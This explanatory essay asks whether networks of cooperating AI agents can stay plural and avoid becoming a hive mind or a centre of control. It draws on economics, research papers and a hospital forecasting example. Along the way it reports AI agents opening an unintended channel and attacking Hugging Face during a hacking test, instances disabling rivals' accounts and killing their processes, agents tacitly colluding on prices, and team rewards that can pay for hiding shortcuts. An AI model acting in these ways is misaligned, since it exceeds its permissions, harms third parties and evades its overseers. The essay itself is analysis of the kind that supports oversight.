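# Can networks of cooperating AI agents be collectively intelligent without becoming a hive mind or a centre of control?

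## What separates a collective, a hive mind and a centre of control

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions itself. A network of agents can sometimes solve problems that its members could not solve as well, or at all, alone. Researchers call this collective intelligence. It is an open question whether such a network can stay plural, with members that keep different goals, judgements and owners while they cooperate. Cooperation might instead fuse the members into a single actor (a hive mind) or leave a few people, companies or coordinating agents in charge of all the others (a centre of control).

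The question became pressing in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

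Companies also build such groups on purpose. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other, its researcher Noam Brown said in interviews brought together in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. In September the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days, though Brown gave less than a tenth of the credit to using many agents and the rest to the underlying model. But when Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, they found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents. The main exception is coding, where commercial products already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

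### Agents, links and copies

Most of the agents discussed here combine a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with software that lets the model act. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it works in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. They use "planning" and "pursuing objectives" to describe patterns in what a system does, without claiming that it has understanding or intent.

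Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's definition, in which agents perform goal-directed actions across several domains "with limited external control". That wording is awkward in a discussion of control because it assumes part of what is in dispute. Defining an agent by the loop avoids this assumption, since an agent can run through the loop under close supervision or under none.

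Agents form a network once one can affect what another does or knows. The link may be a message in ordinary language, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both can read and edit. An agent that changes a shared file doesn't have to address anyone. Another agent can come across the change later and act on it, much as ants follow scent that other ants have laid down. Biologists call this kind of indirect coordination stigmergy.

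Agents can also hand work to each other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the word "delegation" only when authority, responsibility and accountability pass along with the task. Many systems use an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

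*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats an agent as delegated for as long as somebody has the authority to revoke or override its mandate, even if it works unattended. If nobody does, the agent is autonomous, even if another agent built it. The same test of retained authority can identify a centre of control, which is a person, organisation or agent able to set the goals of most of a network, or to change or stop most of its members. An owner who holds a working off switch is therefore a centre of control even if they never intervene, while an agent whose suggestions the others may ignore is not.

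The agents in a network are often copies of one model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. An instance is one running copy with its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it has received so far. Two instances of one model can therefore know different things and do different jobs, but they can also behave more alike than people would. In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. That coincidence did little harm. Correlated errors, which occur when agents tend to get the same questions wrong, are more serious because agreement among a hundred instances may then be much weaker evidence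 than agreement among a hundred independent agents.

### A hundred agents for a hundred hospitals

An invented example helps to distinguish the ways of organising such agents. A hundred hospitals each need to know how many flu patients to expect over the next two weeks to plan beds and staff. Each has an agent that can read the hospital's admission records.

In a decentralised collective, every hospital picks its own agent and tells it what to forecast. A children's hospital asks about the under-fives, a large general hospital about intensive-care beds. The agents swap forecasts and the reasons behind them, and each decides how much weight to give to what it receives. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab by Singh, Lu and colleagues, describes this sort of arrangement, in which parties with different data and computing power collaborate through agreed standards,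 as on the internet, without central oversight. The arrangement allows differences in judgement but cannot guarantee them. If all hundred hospitals bought the same model, much of the difference would disappear.

In a swarm, the exchange is simpler and more local. Each agent looks only at the nearest few hospitals, raises its forecast when theirs rise, and leaves a mark on a shared map. Each mark fades after some days. A wave of infection travelling along a railway line would show up on the map even though no agent had worked out that there was one.

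*LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) gives four principles of the classical idea of a swarm: decentralisation, simple members, patterns that emerge from their interaction, and the ability to grow. One of its two cases is a simulated flock, in which each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, moves toward their average position and matches their speed and direction. The other is a colony of simulated ants that prefer paths with more scent. The scent evaporates, which keeps the ants from settling too early on a poor route, and the fading marks on the hospital map would have the same effect. Language models fit the classical idea imperfectly because they are not simple. When a language model applied the flocking rules to just three simulated birds in that study, the runs took about 300 times as long as with ordinary code and scored lower on both cohesion and spacing.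 *Waggle* (2026) stays closer to the classical idea, with interchangeable language-model agents that share one local rule.

Outside this literature, people use "swarm" much more loosely. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* applies it to any group of AIs that work together toward a shared goal. *Agent swarms*, a page from Defra, the British environment department, uses it for specialist agents under a central orchestrator, which is close to the opposite of a flock. The psychologist Michael Morris keeps to the narrow sense. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), he writes that a swarm has "no head to cut off" and argues that the OpenAI agents, with their shared norms, were something else. Textbooks such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrast swarms of many simple agents with systems of a few complex ones, but a thousand language-model agents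 fit neither category because they are both many and complex. A workable core meaning of "swarm" is many agents that coordinate through local signals or messages and have no appointed leader.

Federated learning is a way of training a model and doesn't determine how agents act afterwards. The hundred hospitals train one forecasting model together without pooling patient records. Each keeps its own records and sends model updates to a central server, which combines them. Singh and colleagues object that the orchestrator of this process centralises control over access and distribution, so everyone else's incentives have to align with its own. They also note that peer-to-peer versions remove the central orchestrator.

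Under centralised control, one company runs all hundred agents. Its orchestrator gives each agent a region, merges the results and sends the hospitals a single forecast. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, because one organisation governs every agent and can act on all of them unilaterally. They distinguish it from federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules and none can act unilaterally on all of them, and from open environments, which have no central authority. Federated governance is not the same as federated learning. The hospitals' decentralised collective would be an example of federated governance if the hospitals signed a common set of rules.

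| | Who sets the goals | Who chooses the actions | Who can change or stop the agents | How alike the agents are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised collective | Each hospital, for its own agent | Each agent, after weighing what the others send | Each hospital, for its own agent only | Anything from a hundred different models to a hundred copies |
| Swarm | Whoever wrote the local rule | Each agent, in reaction to its neighbours | Each hospital, for its own agent; whoever maintains the rule or the map, for all of them | Nearly identical in the rule they follow |
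| Federated learning | The coordinator, for what the model forecasts; each hospital, for how to use it | Each hospital's agent | The coordinator, for the shared model; each hospital can leave | One shared model, different local records |
| Centralised control | The company or its client | The orchestrator, for the division of work; the agents, for single steps | The company | As alike as the company chooses |

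The swarm's entry under changing and stopping is easy to overlook because a swarm has no leader. But somebody maintains its rule and its map, and a person who could alter the map could steer all hundred forecasts without giving an order. Morris observes that a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray, because each member follows its neighbours, so an intruder might not even need to alter the map.

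### Unity of purpose and concentration of control

Who can stop a group of agents doesn't depend on how similar they are, since copies of one model can have different owners and one owner can run many different agents. Similar agents also don't necessarily share a purpose. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They mistook each other for saboteurs and retaliated by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 reached a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

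Unity of purpose is the degree to which a group's behaviour serves one goal. When it is high, the group is a collective agent, which some sources call a "super-agent". An observer can predict the group's joint behaviour well by treating it as one actor with one goal, and researchers have proposed formal tests for this. A hive mind is a collective agent whose members also think alike and put the group's aim before their own tasks. Concentration of control is a separate dimension, the extent to which one party can direct, change or stop the network. Unity of purpose and concentration of control can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

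| | No centre of control | A centre of control |
|---|---|---|
| **One purpose** | A bee colony | One company's copies under one orchestrator |
| **Separate purposes** | A market | One firm directing unlike agents |

This grid helps sort cases but is not an established theory. Both dimensions vary by degree, neither has an agreed scale, and a network can move between cells over time. For example, the hospitals' agents might share one aim during an epidemic and return to their separate aims afterwards.

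Bees are the standard example of a hive without a ruler. The AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger told CBS News that a colony "may even be better viewed as having one single mind", yet bees divide up their tasks without direction from a queen. Nobody could stop such a group by removing its leader, because it has none. Not all cooperative animals are organised this way, however. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts them into decentralised, centralised and hybrid kinds, so we can conclude little from a comparison with nature unless we specify the animal.

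Businesses often have a centre of control without a hive mind. Suppose a hospital group rents forecasting, staffing and purchasing agents from three different suppliers. The staffing agent tries to cut overtime and the purchasing agent tries to avoid waste, and in a bad flu week they work against each other. The hospital group can still switch off any of them. If it instead ran a hundred copies of one model under a single orchestrator, these conflicts might disappear, but a mistake by the orchestrator or a flaw in the model would affect every ward at once.

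In a market, each agent has its own aim and its own owner, and nobody runs the whole. The agents can still come to coordinate their prices without anyone taking command. Anthropic had three to eight profit-seeking agents price goods that cost them all the same. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no direct channel still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

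A network's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is a collective, a hive mind or a centre of control. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of groups of AI personas that spread propaganda. The paper's definition, as quoted in ScienceBlog's *The Rise of the AI Swarms*, says the personas keep persistent identities and vary their tone while coordinating toward shared objectives. ScienceBlog describes them as taking orders from a single central command. A reader would see a crowd of people with different opinions, but the network would not be plural.

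### Four competing answers

One answer to the opening question is that cooperating agents can remain plural, but that this depends more on institutions than on the agents' character. Anthropic notes that markets, courts and peer review change the incentives around communication so that people discover and correct misplaced trust, without making individuals better judges of truth. Agents do not yet have equivalent institutions. If people can build them, a network might get its work done even while its agents disagree.

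On a less hopeful view, cooperation itself fuses agents into one. Hammond and colleagues count "emergent agency" among the main risk factors in multi-agent systems, meaning that a group can acquire goals or capabilities that none of its members has, even when each member is harmless. Such a collective agent could arise without anyone designing or wanting it.

Others expect a few people or organisations to end up in control, whatever the agents' purposes turn out to be. Somebody owns the model, runs the server or merges the results, and hospitals that share a federated model depend on whoever does this. Fusion could also happen in the same network.

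One can also expect a network to stay without a centre and see that as the danger. Liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that it fails when causes are spread over thousands of interactions. Testing has a related problem, since safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. A hundred hospital agents might each pass inspection and still do damage together, and each hospital could shut down only its own agent.

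## The case that many agents can be intelligent together without a centre

The best-known argument that a group can act intelligently with nobody in charge comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan their own part of it. He based his answer on who has the relevant knowledge. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. A central office that works from statistics loses these local, short-lived facts, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the people who know the local facts should make the decisions, provided that something connects their decisions to everyone else's.

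Prices make that connection. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source has failed. Tin users don't need to know which. The price rises, so they use less tin, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Tens of thousands of people save tin although nobody has given an order and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

### How a price could route a task

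The same mechanism could distribute work among AI agents with different owners. Suppose an agent at one of the hundred hospitals needs the figures from 2,000 scanned admission forms by six in the morning. It announces the job and a maximum price of £40. Three other agents respond. Each works out the lowest price at which the job is worth taking by adding its running cost to the profit from any other work it would have to turn down.

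| Agent | Running cost | Profit given up | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | £30 | £0 | £30 |
| Document reader in Leeds, busy tonight | £5 | £20 | £25 |
| Document reader in Porto, idle tonight | £8 | £0 | £8 |

The Porto agent can offer £10, undercut both rivals and still make a profit. The hospital's agent accepts without knowing that the machines in Leeds are busy and those in Porto idle. If an insurer books the Porto agent the next night, that agent's price goes up and the hospital's work moves to whichever agent is then cheapest. The limit a hospital sets also reflects how urgent its work is. A hospital with full wards will raise its limit, while one that wants the figures for an annual report can wait for a quiet night. The job reaches a suitable agent even though no participant knows everyone's costs, spare capacity and needs.

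Tin is easier to trade than analysis, however, because one tonne of a given grade is much like another. Analysis varies in quality, and the hospital's agent might not notice that the cheapest document reader gets one form in fifty wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that argues for markets of agents, warns of a related problem, which is that careful agents can lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and money.

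Hayek also limited his claim, conceding that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge. A model trained on much of the world's scientific writing resembles such a body, so his argument gives little reason to expect many different models where a job needs only general knowledge. His argument applies to facts such as who has spare machines tonight and how badly a hospital needs its figures.

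### Broad ability from narrow parts

Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that very capable AI could be a collection of services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services and offered it as an alternative to the long-standing assumption that such AI would be a single agent that improves itself and pursues lasting goals. Each service performs a bounded task for a client, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. The collection as a whole becomes general because it includes services that develop new ones. If a client wants something that no existing system can do, these development services interpret the request, build a system, test it and upgrade it after use.

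Drexler reasoned that no single task requires every skill, and that customers pay for results, which they can get without a machine that has goals of its own. Efficient training for one task also tends to remove abilities that don't help with it. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

Drexler did not expect the services to merge into one agent either. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into a single goal, and some services would work against each other on purpose, one proposing a design and another looking for faults in it. A client can also consult one service and ignore its competitor, which would make no sense if both were parts of one mind. But he did not rule out a merger, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems, and dangerous agent-like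 behaviour might likewise emerge from interacting services.

Drexler's model offers more protection against a hive mind than against a centre of control. He expected developers to pool the experience of all the systems they had deployed, as a carmaker can train its self-driving software on journeys from the whole fleet. A thousand cars gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car falls by the same factor, which gives one company a strong reason to run thousands of agents. Drexler also saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, a view that later events have partly contradicted. The same large language model can now translate, write code and hold a conversation, although it often does so one bounded request at a time, much as a service would.

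Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of many limited systems to an economic setting. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. Agents would pass each task to the one with the best skills or tools for it, and would split up tasks that none could do alone.

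Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results in a summary. The four agents can produce the report together, though none of them could do so alone.

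The example shows how skills add up, but it has an orchestrator, A, in the middle. Whether A is a centre of control depends on who owns the others. If B, C and D have their own owners and other customers, A can give them tasks for one report but can't change them, switch them off or stop them working for someone else. If one company owns all four, that company is a centre of control, even though the agents divide the work in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call it "not inconceivable" that a patchwork could also form without a central orchestrator, with agents finding each other and borrowing or buying skills directly.

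The economic argument for a patchwork is that the most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents, and developers put more effort into directing each job to a suitable agent than into building one model that does everything. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents. People might supply some of the missing skills, and Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and people did only narrow tasks for them. People might not notice at first that such a network had become generally intelligent, because there would be no single system to test.

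How quickly such an economy grows depends on how easily agents can connect. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to reach tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them contact one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as the skills of individual agents. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network will remain sparse. If standards make it almost effortless, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards.

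### A plural intelligence explosion

The phrase "intelligence explosion" usually refers to a machine that improves itself until it far surpasses people. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single such mind "almost certainly wrong". In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new and larger social units rather than from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the previous one had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the wider economy. The researchers expect the next leap to resemble the growth of a city, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions,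 of AI agents.

Their experimental evidence comes from inside single models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers, two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote steps that resembled a debate, with claims from one point of view questioned and checked from another. The researchers primed and amplified this conversation, and concluded from the effects that it accounts for the models' better results on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate. Evans and colleagues report that when developers reward a model only for correct answers, it becomes more conversational without further prompting.

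This is evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but only weak evidence for a network of separate agents, because the whole debate takes place in one model with one owner. A company whose model can produce such a debate internally may have less need for anyone else's model. The history is ambiguous for a similar reason, since a system of grain accounts can be more complex than any scribe understands and still serve one ruler.

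*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers how groups of human-level agents might together reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it characterises as greater cognitive ability than that of large human organisations. One route is a decentralised economy, where agents respond to local incentives, and auctions and prices combine their decisions. The economy as a whole could solve problems that no participant understands.

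The other route is a centrally steered collective, in the extreme case one made of copies of a single agent. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because one person can listen to only so many others. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and so gather information and plan for all of them directly. This seriously challenges Hayek's argument, because much of the local knowledge that never reached his central planner in usable form might reach an AI planner.

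Genewein and colleagues expect different situations to favour different forms. They do not predict which will prevail, but they want researchers to learn how to influence the outcome. They cast some doubt on the idea that networks of agents owe their strength to complementary skills. They say specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because developers give one generalist model different instructions. The gains from using many agents therefore often come from working in parallel, and a company can get those gains from a hundred copies of its own model.

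In their patchwork hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues credit networks with a useful variety of skills, but they also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. A network can't have the full benefit of both, because agents that are more alike have less to offer each other.

### Governing visible transactions

Suppose the revenue figure in the financial report is wrong. If four agents made the report and kept records, an investigator could compare the filings with what C passed to D and find where the error came in. If one model did all the work, the investigator would have to interpret the model's calculations or rely on its account of its reasoning. This is why Tomašev and colleagues think a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Overseers could set rules for the exchanges they can observe, and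 slow down or block dangerous ones, without first understanding the inner workings of each model.

Drexler made the related point that engineers can examine a component separately, compare it with a competing one and have another system search for faults in both. It is much harder to test one part of an agent whose abilities and goals are all in the same model, especially if the agent has reasons to deceive its testers.

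Evans and colleagues think the number of agents is also a reason to govern them through institutions. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and think it cannot scale to billions of agents. Human societies rely more on defined roles, such as "judge" and "attorney", which allow a court to function whoever fills them. AI agents could fill similar roles and check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

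But transactions are visible only if somebody makes them visible. The OpenAI agents in the July incident used a channel the company had not intended them to have. Agents can also coordinate without exchanging anything. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, and Anthropic's agents matched each other's public prices in much the same way. The safeguards in *Distributional AGI Safety* include a central register of agents and a means of pausing nearly all activity in the market. Whoever operated that pause could stop most of the network, so the market that its proponents consider governable would have a centre of control, even if the operator used this power only in emergencies.

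### Would one integrated agent do better?

An older objection is that AI systems confined to narrow roles lose out to systems that act for themselves. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares "tool AIs", which give people information to act on, such as a suggested route, with "agent AIs", which act themselves, such as a self-driving car.

If a person has to approve every decision, and this takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. In general, if the slow step takes a fraction *f* of the time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. As AI improves, companies have more to gain from removing the person.

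Gwern also argues that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict human moves but became superhuman only after it had played against itself. An agent can also just give advice, as a tool does, so with enough data to learn when to hold back, it should do at least as well as a tool in any situation.

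The essay is about tools under human supervision, and Gwern makes no argument about networks of them. Drexler's services can include agents, and a patchwork consists of agents, so his objection does not directly refute either model. But his reasoning about speed also applies to networks. Agents with different owners have to find each other, agree on terms and check the results. If these steps take a fifth of the total time and do not get faster, better agents can speed up the network at most fivefold, while an integrated system could avoid that limit.

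However, the argument about freedom of action favours trade. An agent that can hire others can also choose not to, so in principle it should do at least as well as one that must do everything itself. Together, the two arguments suggest an economy with some very capable agents that buy help when it is worth the trouble, much as large companies do.

How often using many agents will be worth the trouble depends partly on what single models can do. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no model had come close to the full range of human cognitive skills and that most could not complete software tasks of more than three hours. The three-hour figure already looks out of date. Genewein and colleagues say that AI can now translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks, though only at great expense. A skilled programmer would need far more than three hours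 to do that.

The example doesn't show that one agent could do such a job alone, or that the models' other skills are equally strong. But the longer a single model can stay on task, the less reason developers have to divide a long job among several agents.

### Cost, private knowledge and ownership

Separate agents can still be cheaper, but only if cooperation doesn't cost too much. Running the scanned forms through the general-purpose model cost £30, against £8 for the specialist in Porto. If it costs another £2 to find the specialist, agree on terms and check its work, the saving is £20. But Genewein and colleagues calculate that, if trends in hardware and algorithms continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. After two years at that rate, the forms would cost about £1.90 on the general model and 50 pence on the specialist, and the difference would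 no longer cover the £2. Better protocols might also reduce the £2, and the saving would still be worthwhile on very large jobs. For small jobs, people will probably use whichever general model they already have.

Private knowledge is a more durable reason. Fast communication helps with facts that are hard to send, but their owners may still want to keep some facts private. Privacy law may forbid a hospital from sharing its admission records. The company in Porto would only lose money by revealing that its machines were idle and that it would have accepted £8. Their agents can still share a forecast or a price without revealing the information behind it.

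Separate ownership depends least on the limits of today's models. If two hospitals both want the last available intensive-care team, a more intelligent agent can predict the results of each choice more accurately, but the hospitals may still disagree about whose patients should come first. Each therefore has a reason to want an agent that represents it. A hundred copies of the best model could serve a hundred different goals, as long as each hospital really controlled its own copy. If they all rented the model from one supplier, that supplier could change every agent with a single update.

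## The case that cooperating agents become one agent

A hundred copies of one model can serve a hundred hospitals with different goals only if each copy keeps putting its own hospital first. There are three main reasons to doubt that they would: the copies have a common origin, their developers may have trained them to work as a team, and a group may need a single goal to decide consistently.

### Copies that accept deletion

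The argument from common origin is older than today's language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. He called a group of related copies a "superorganism" if each copy was ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, and he argued that in open competition such groups would drive out copies that look after themselves. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied this argument to intelligent programs in general.

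Suppose an emulated accountant does her best work at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. Her employer saves the program in that state, starts a copy whenever a short job comes in, and deletes the copy when the job is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The copies would try to escape if they wanted to go on living, but not if they cared only that some copy carried on. An employer with willing copies could also teach a million of them by different methods, make the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest.

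Competition would turn this advantage into dominance. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody will make another, so wages fall and hardware prices rise until a copy earns only what it costs to run. Suppose that is £10 an hour. If the members of a superorganism do a fifth more work, they can pay up to £12 an hour for the same hardware, pricing out self-concerned copies. A government could ban the practice, but Shulman expected a country that did so to fall behind any that did not.

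In Shulman's argument, copies can have different reasons for accepting deletion. Some might share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which a copy can provide. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers believed or leaned toward believing that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other copies might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If emulation A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, it will usually do best if B and C care equally about each other.

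One difficulty is that copies change. Shulman proposed a time limit. A copy that consents to deletion after a short period has little time to develop values of its own, and a fresh copy with the original values replaces it. One commenter in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion, doubted that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from its other parts. If the commenter is right, a copy might be unable to learn a new job without its values changing too. But another point raised in the discussion was that a large organism can tolerate a few rebels, so a superorganism would not need identical members.

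Like Shulman's short-lived copies, each instance of an agent today starts from the same saved model and usually ends when its job is finished. But companies can run agents this way without first finding a model willing to sacrifice itself, so the gain in productivity does not by itself select for loyalty between copies. Shulman's point about trust applies better, because a company can test one saved model exhaustively and then run thousands of instances with the same initial dispositions.

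### A firm made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company with AI in every job. In his example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace some 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. The company could also copy whole teams that work well together and put them on a thousand projects at once.

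Patel argues that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when workers want something other than what their employer wants. A central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies of itself and then absorb what they had learned. The copies might exchange the numerical representations inside their models instead of sentences, with almost no misunderstanding. From outside, the firm would look like one intelligence.

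Patel was only 25% confident that this roughly describes future firms. The economist Ronald Coase explained companies as a way to save on the costs of using a market, so easier coordination inside a company allows it to grow larger. But Patel thinks one such firm might not absorb the whole economy, because its internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses would still be needed to correct them. He also suggests that copies might do better to send each other discrete symbols, which need not be words, than raw internal representations, because the narrower channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful.

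The best reply to both Shulman and Patel is that copies diverge when their contexts, tasks or users differ. Anthropic's three instances of one model fought over a program because each had its own version of the job and did not know who the others were. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* gives a milder example from the July incident, in which some of the OpenAI agents became leaders almost purely because of the information they had come across. Those agents took on different roles, but not necessarily different aims. Pathways AI expects more conflict in groups that take instructions from several users than in groups that take them from one.

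Shulman's time limit protects against gradual drift within a job, but it doesn't remove this source of difference between jobs. Each fresh copy at the children's hospital has the original model's values, but it also has that hospital's instructions.

How long other differences last depends on how agents learn. According to Pathways AI, today's agents struggle to absorb new knowledge from their work, so developers store notes in text files and insert them into the agent's context. If a hospital deletes the notes, its agent is again much like every other copy. Developers want agents whose underlying model changes a little each night, so that they remember what they did 200 days ago. Two copies that learned this way in different hospitals could become permanently different. But the supplier could merge what they learned into one model and send it back to both, as in Patel's firm. Better learning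 could therefore make the copies more distinct or more alike, depending on who is allowed to combine what they learn.

### What a team reward teaches

Developers can also create a common purpose through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When several agents work together, the developer has to choose whether to score each agent's part or the team's result.

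Suppose two agents each write half of a forecasting program, and one notices a mistake in the other's half. If it stops to help, its own half loses one point and the other half gains three.

| | Helper's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent scored on its own half | −1 | +3 |
| Both agents scored on the whole program | +2 | +2 |

When agents are scored separately, helping lowers the helper's score, so training makes it less common. A team score gives the helper two points for the same act, and training then makes helping more common. Over many tasks, each agent learns to act as if the other's success were part of its own.

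The words "as if" matter because an agent could learn different things that produce the same behaviour. It may have learned to pursue the team's success, to do whatever raises the score, or merely to help agents that write the way it does. A developer could not tell these apart while the agent worked with its usual partners, but they would lead to different behaviour with an unfamiliar partner. A team score also rewards an agent that contributed nothing, and if the developer's tests miss a shortcut, it rewards both the agent that took the shortcut and the one that helped to hide it.

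Brown's account of OpenAI's training fits this mechanism. Understanding AI reports that the company encourages its agents to achieve objectives together, although that does not establish that every agent receives the same score. Brown called multi-agent behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, were distracted by messages from other agents, and seemed to prefer working by themselves. He attributed the shift to cooperation mainly to the models becoming more general and powerful. This is some evidence against the idea that copies cooperate simply because they are copies, since the earlier models could be copied just as easily.

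Brown told Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Noam Brown*, that a model does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI has many agents think at the same time. The 10,000 agents that worked on the mathematics problem produced 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in 88 hours. Patel estimated that one person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to get through as much. On this view, a group of agents speeds up one long piece of thinking. Brown conceded that a group is less efficient than a single agent, because no agent in the group has all the context. The agents therefore need ways to combine what they know, even when they have the same aim.

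Cooperating agents can apply their skill to the right task, but they can also jointly pursue a reward that their developers specified badly. Better cooperation makes the second outcome more serious, because the agents no longer get in each other's way. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Xu's Chinese summary of the interview, reports that Brown blamed the July incident on the models' goals and not on the use of many agents.

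Agents may, however, learn to cooperate only with peers on a common task. Training with teammates gives an agent no particular reason to value the success of a rival supplier's agent. The July incident suggests that cooperation can extend at least a little beyond teammates. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how some agents gave up their own runs for the benefit of the group, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But they were still OpenAI agents taking the same kind of test, so the incident is weak evidence of how they would treat an agent with a different owner.

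Understanding AI raises the question of what happens when agents trained to collaborate meet agents that are not their peers on the open internet, and whether someone could trick them into working against their users. For example, one hospital's agent might tell a seller's agent the highest price it would pay, because in training it always did better by sharing what it knew. This would be disloyal to the hospital, but it would not necessarily make the two agents one, because the seller's agent could keep its own information secret and charge that price. Developers could reduce the danger by training agents with rivals as well as teammates, so that they learn when to share.

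### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Agents that have nothing in common might still act as one agent if they make decisions jointly. The mathematics behind this is a social choice theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It applies to any decision-makers with consistent preferences, including AI agents.

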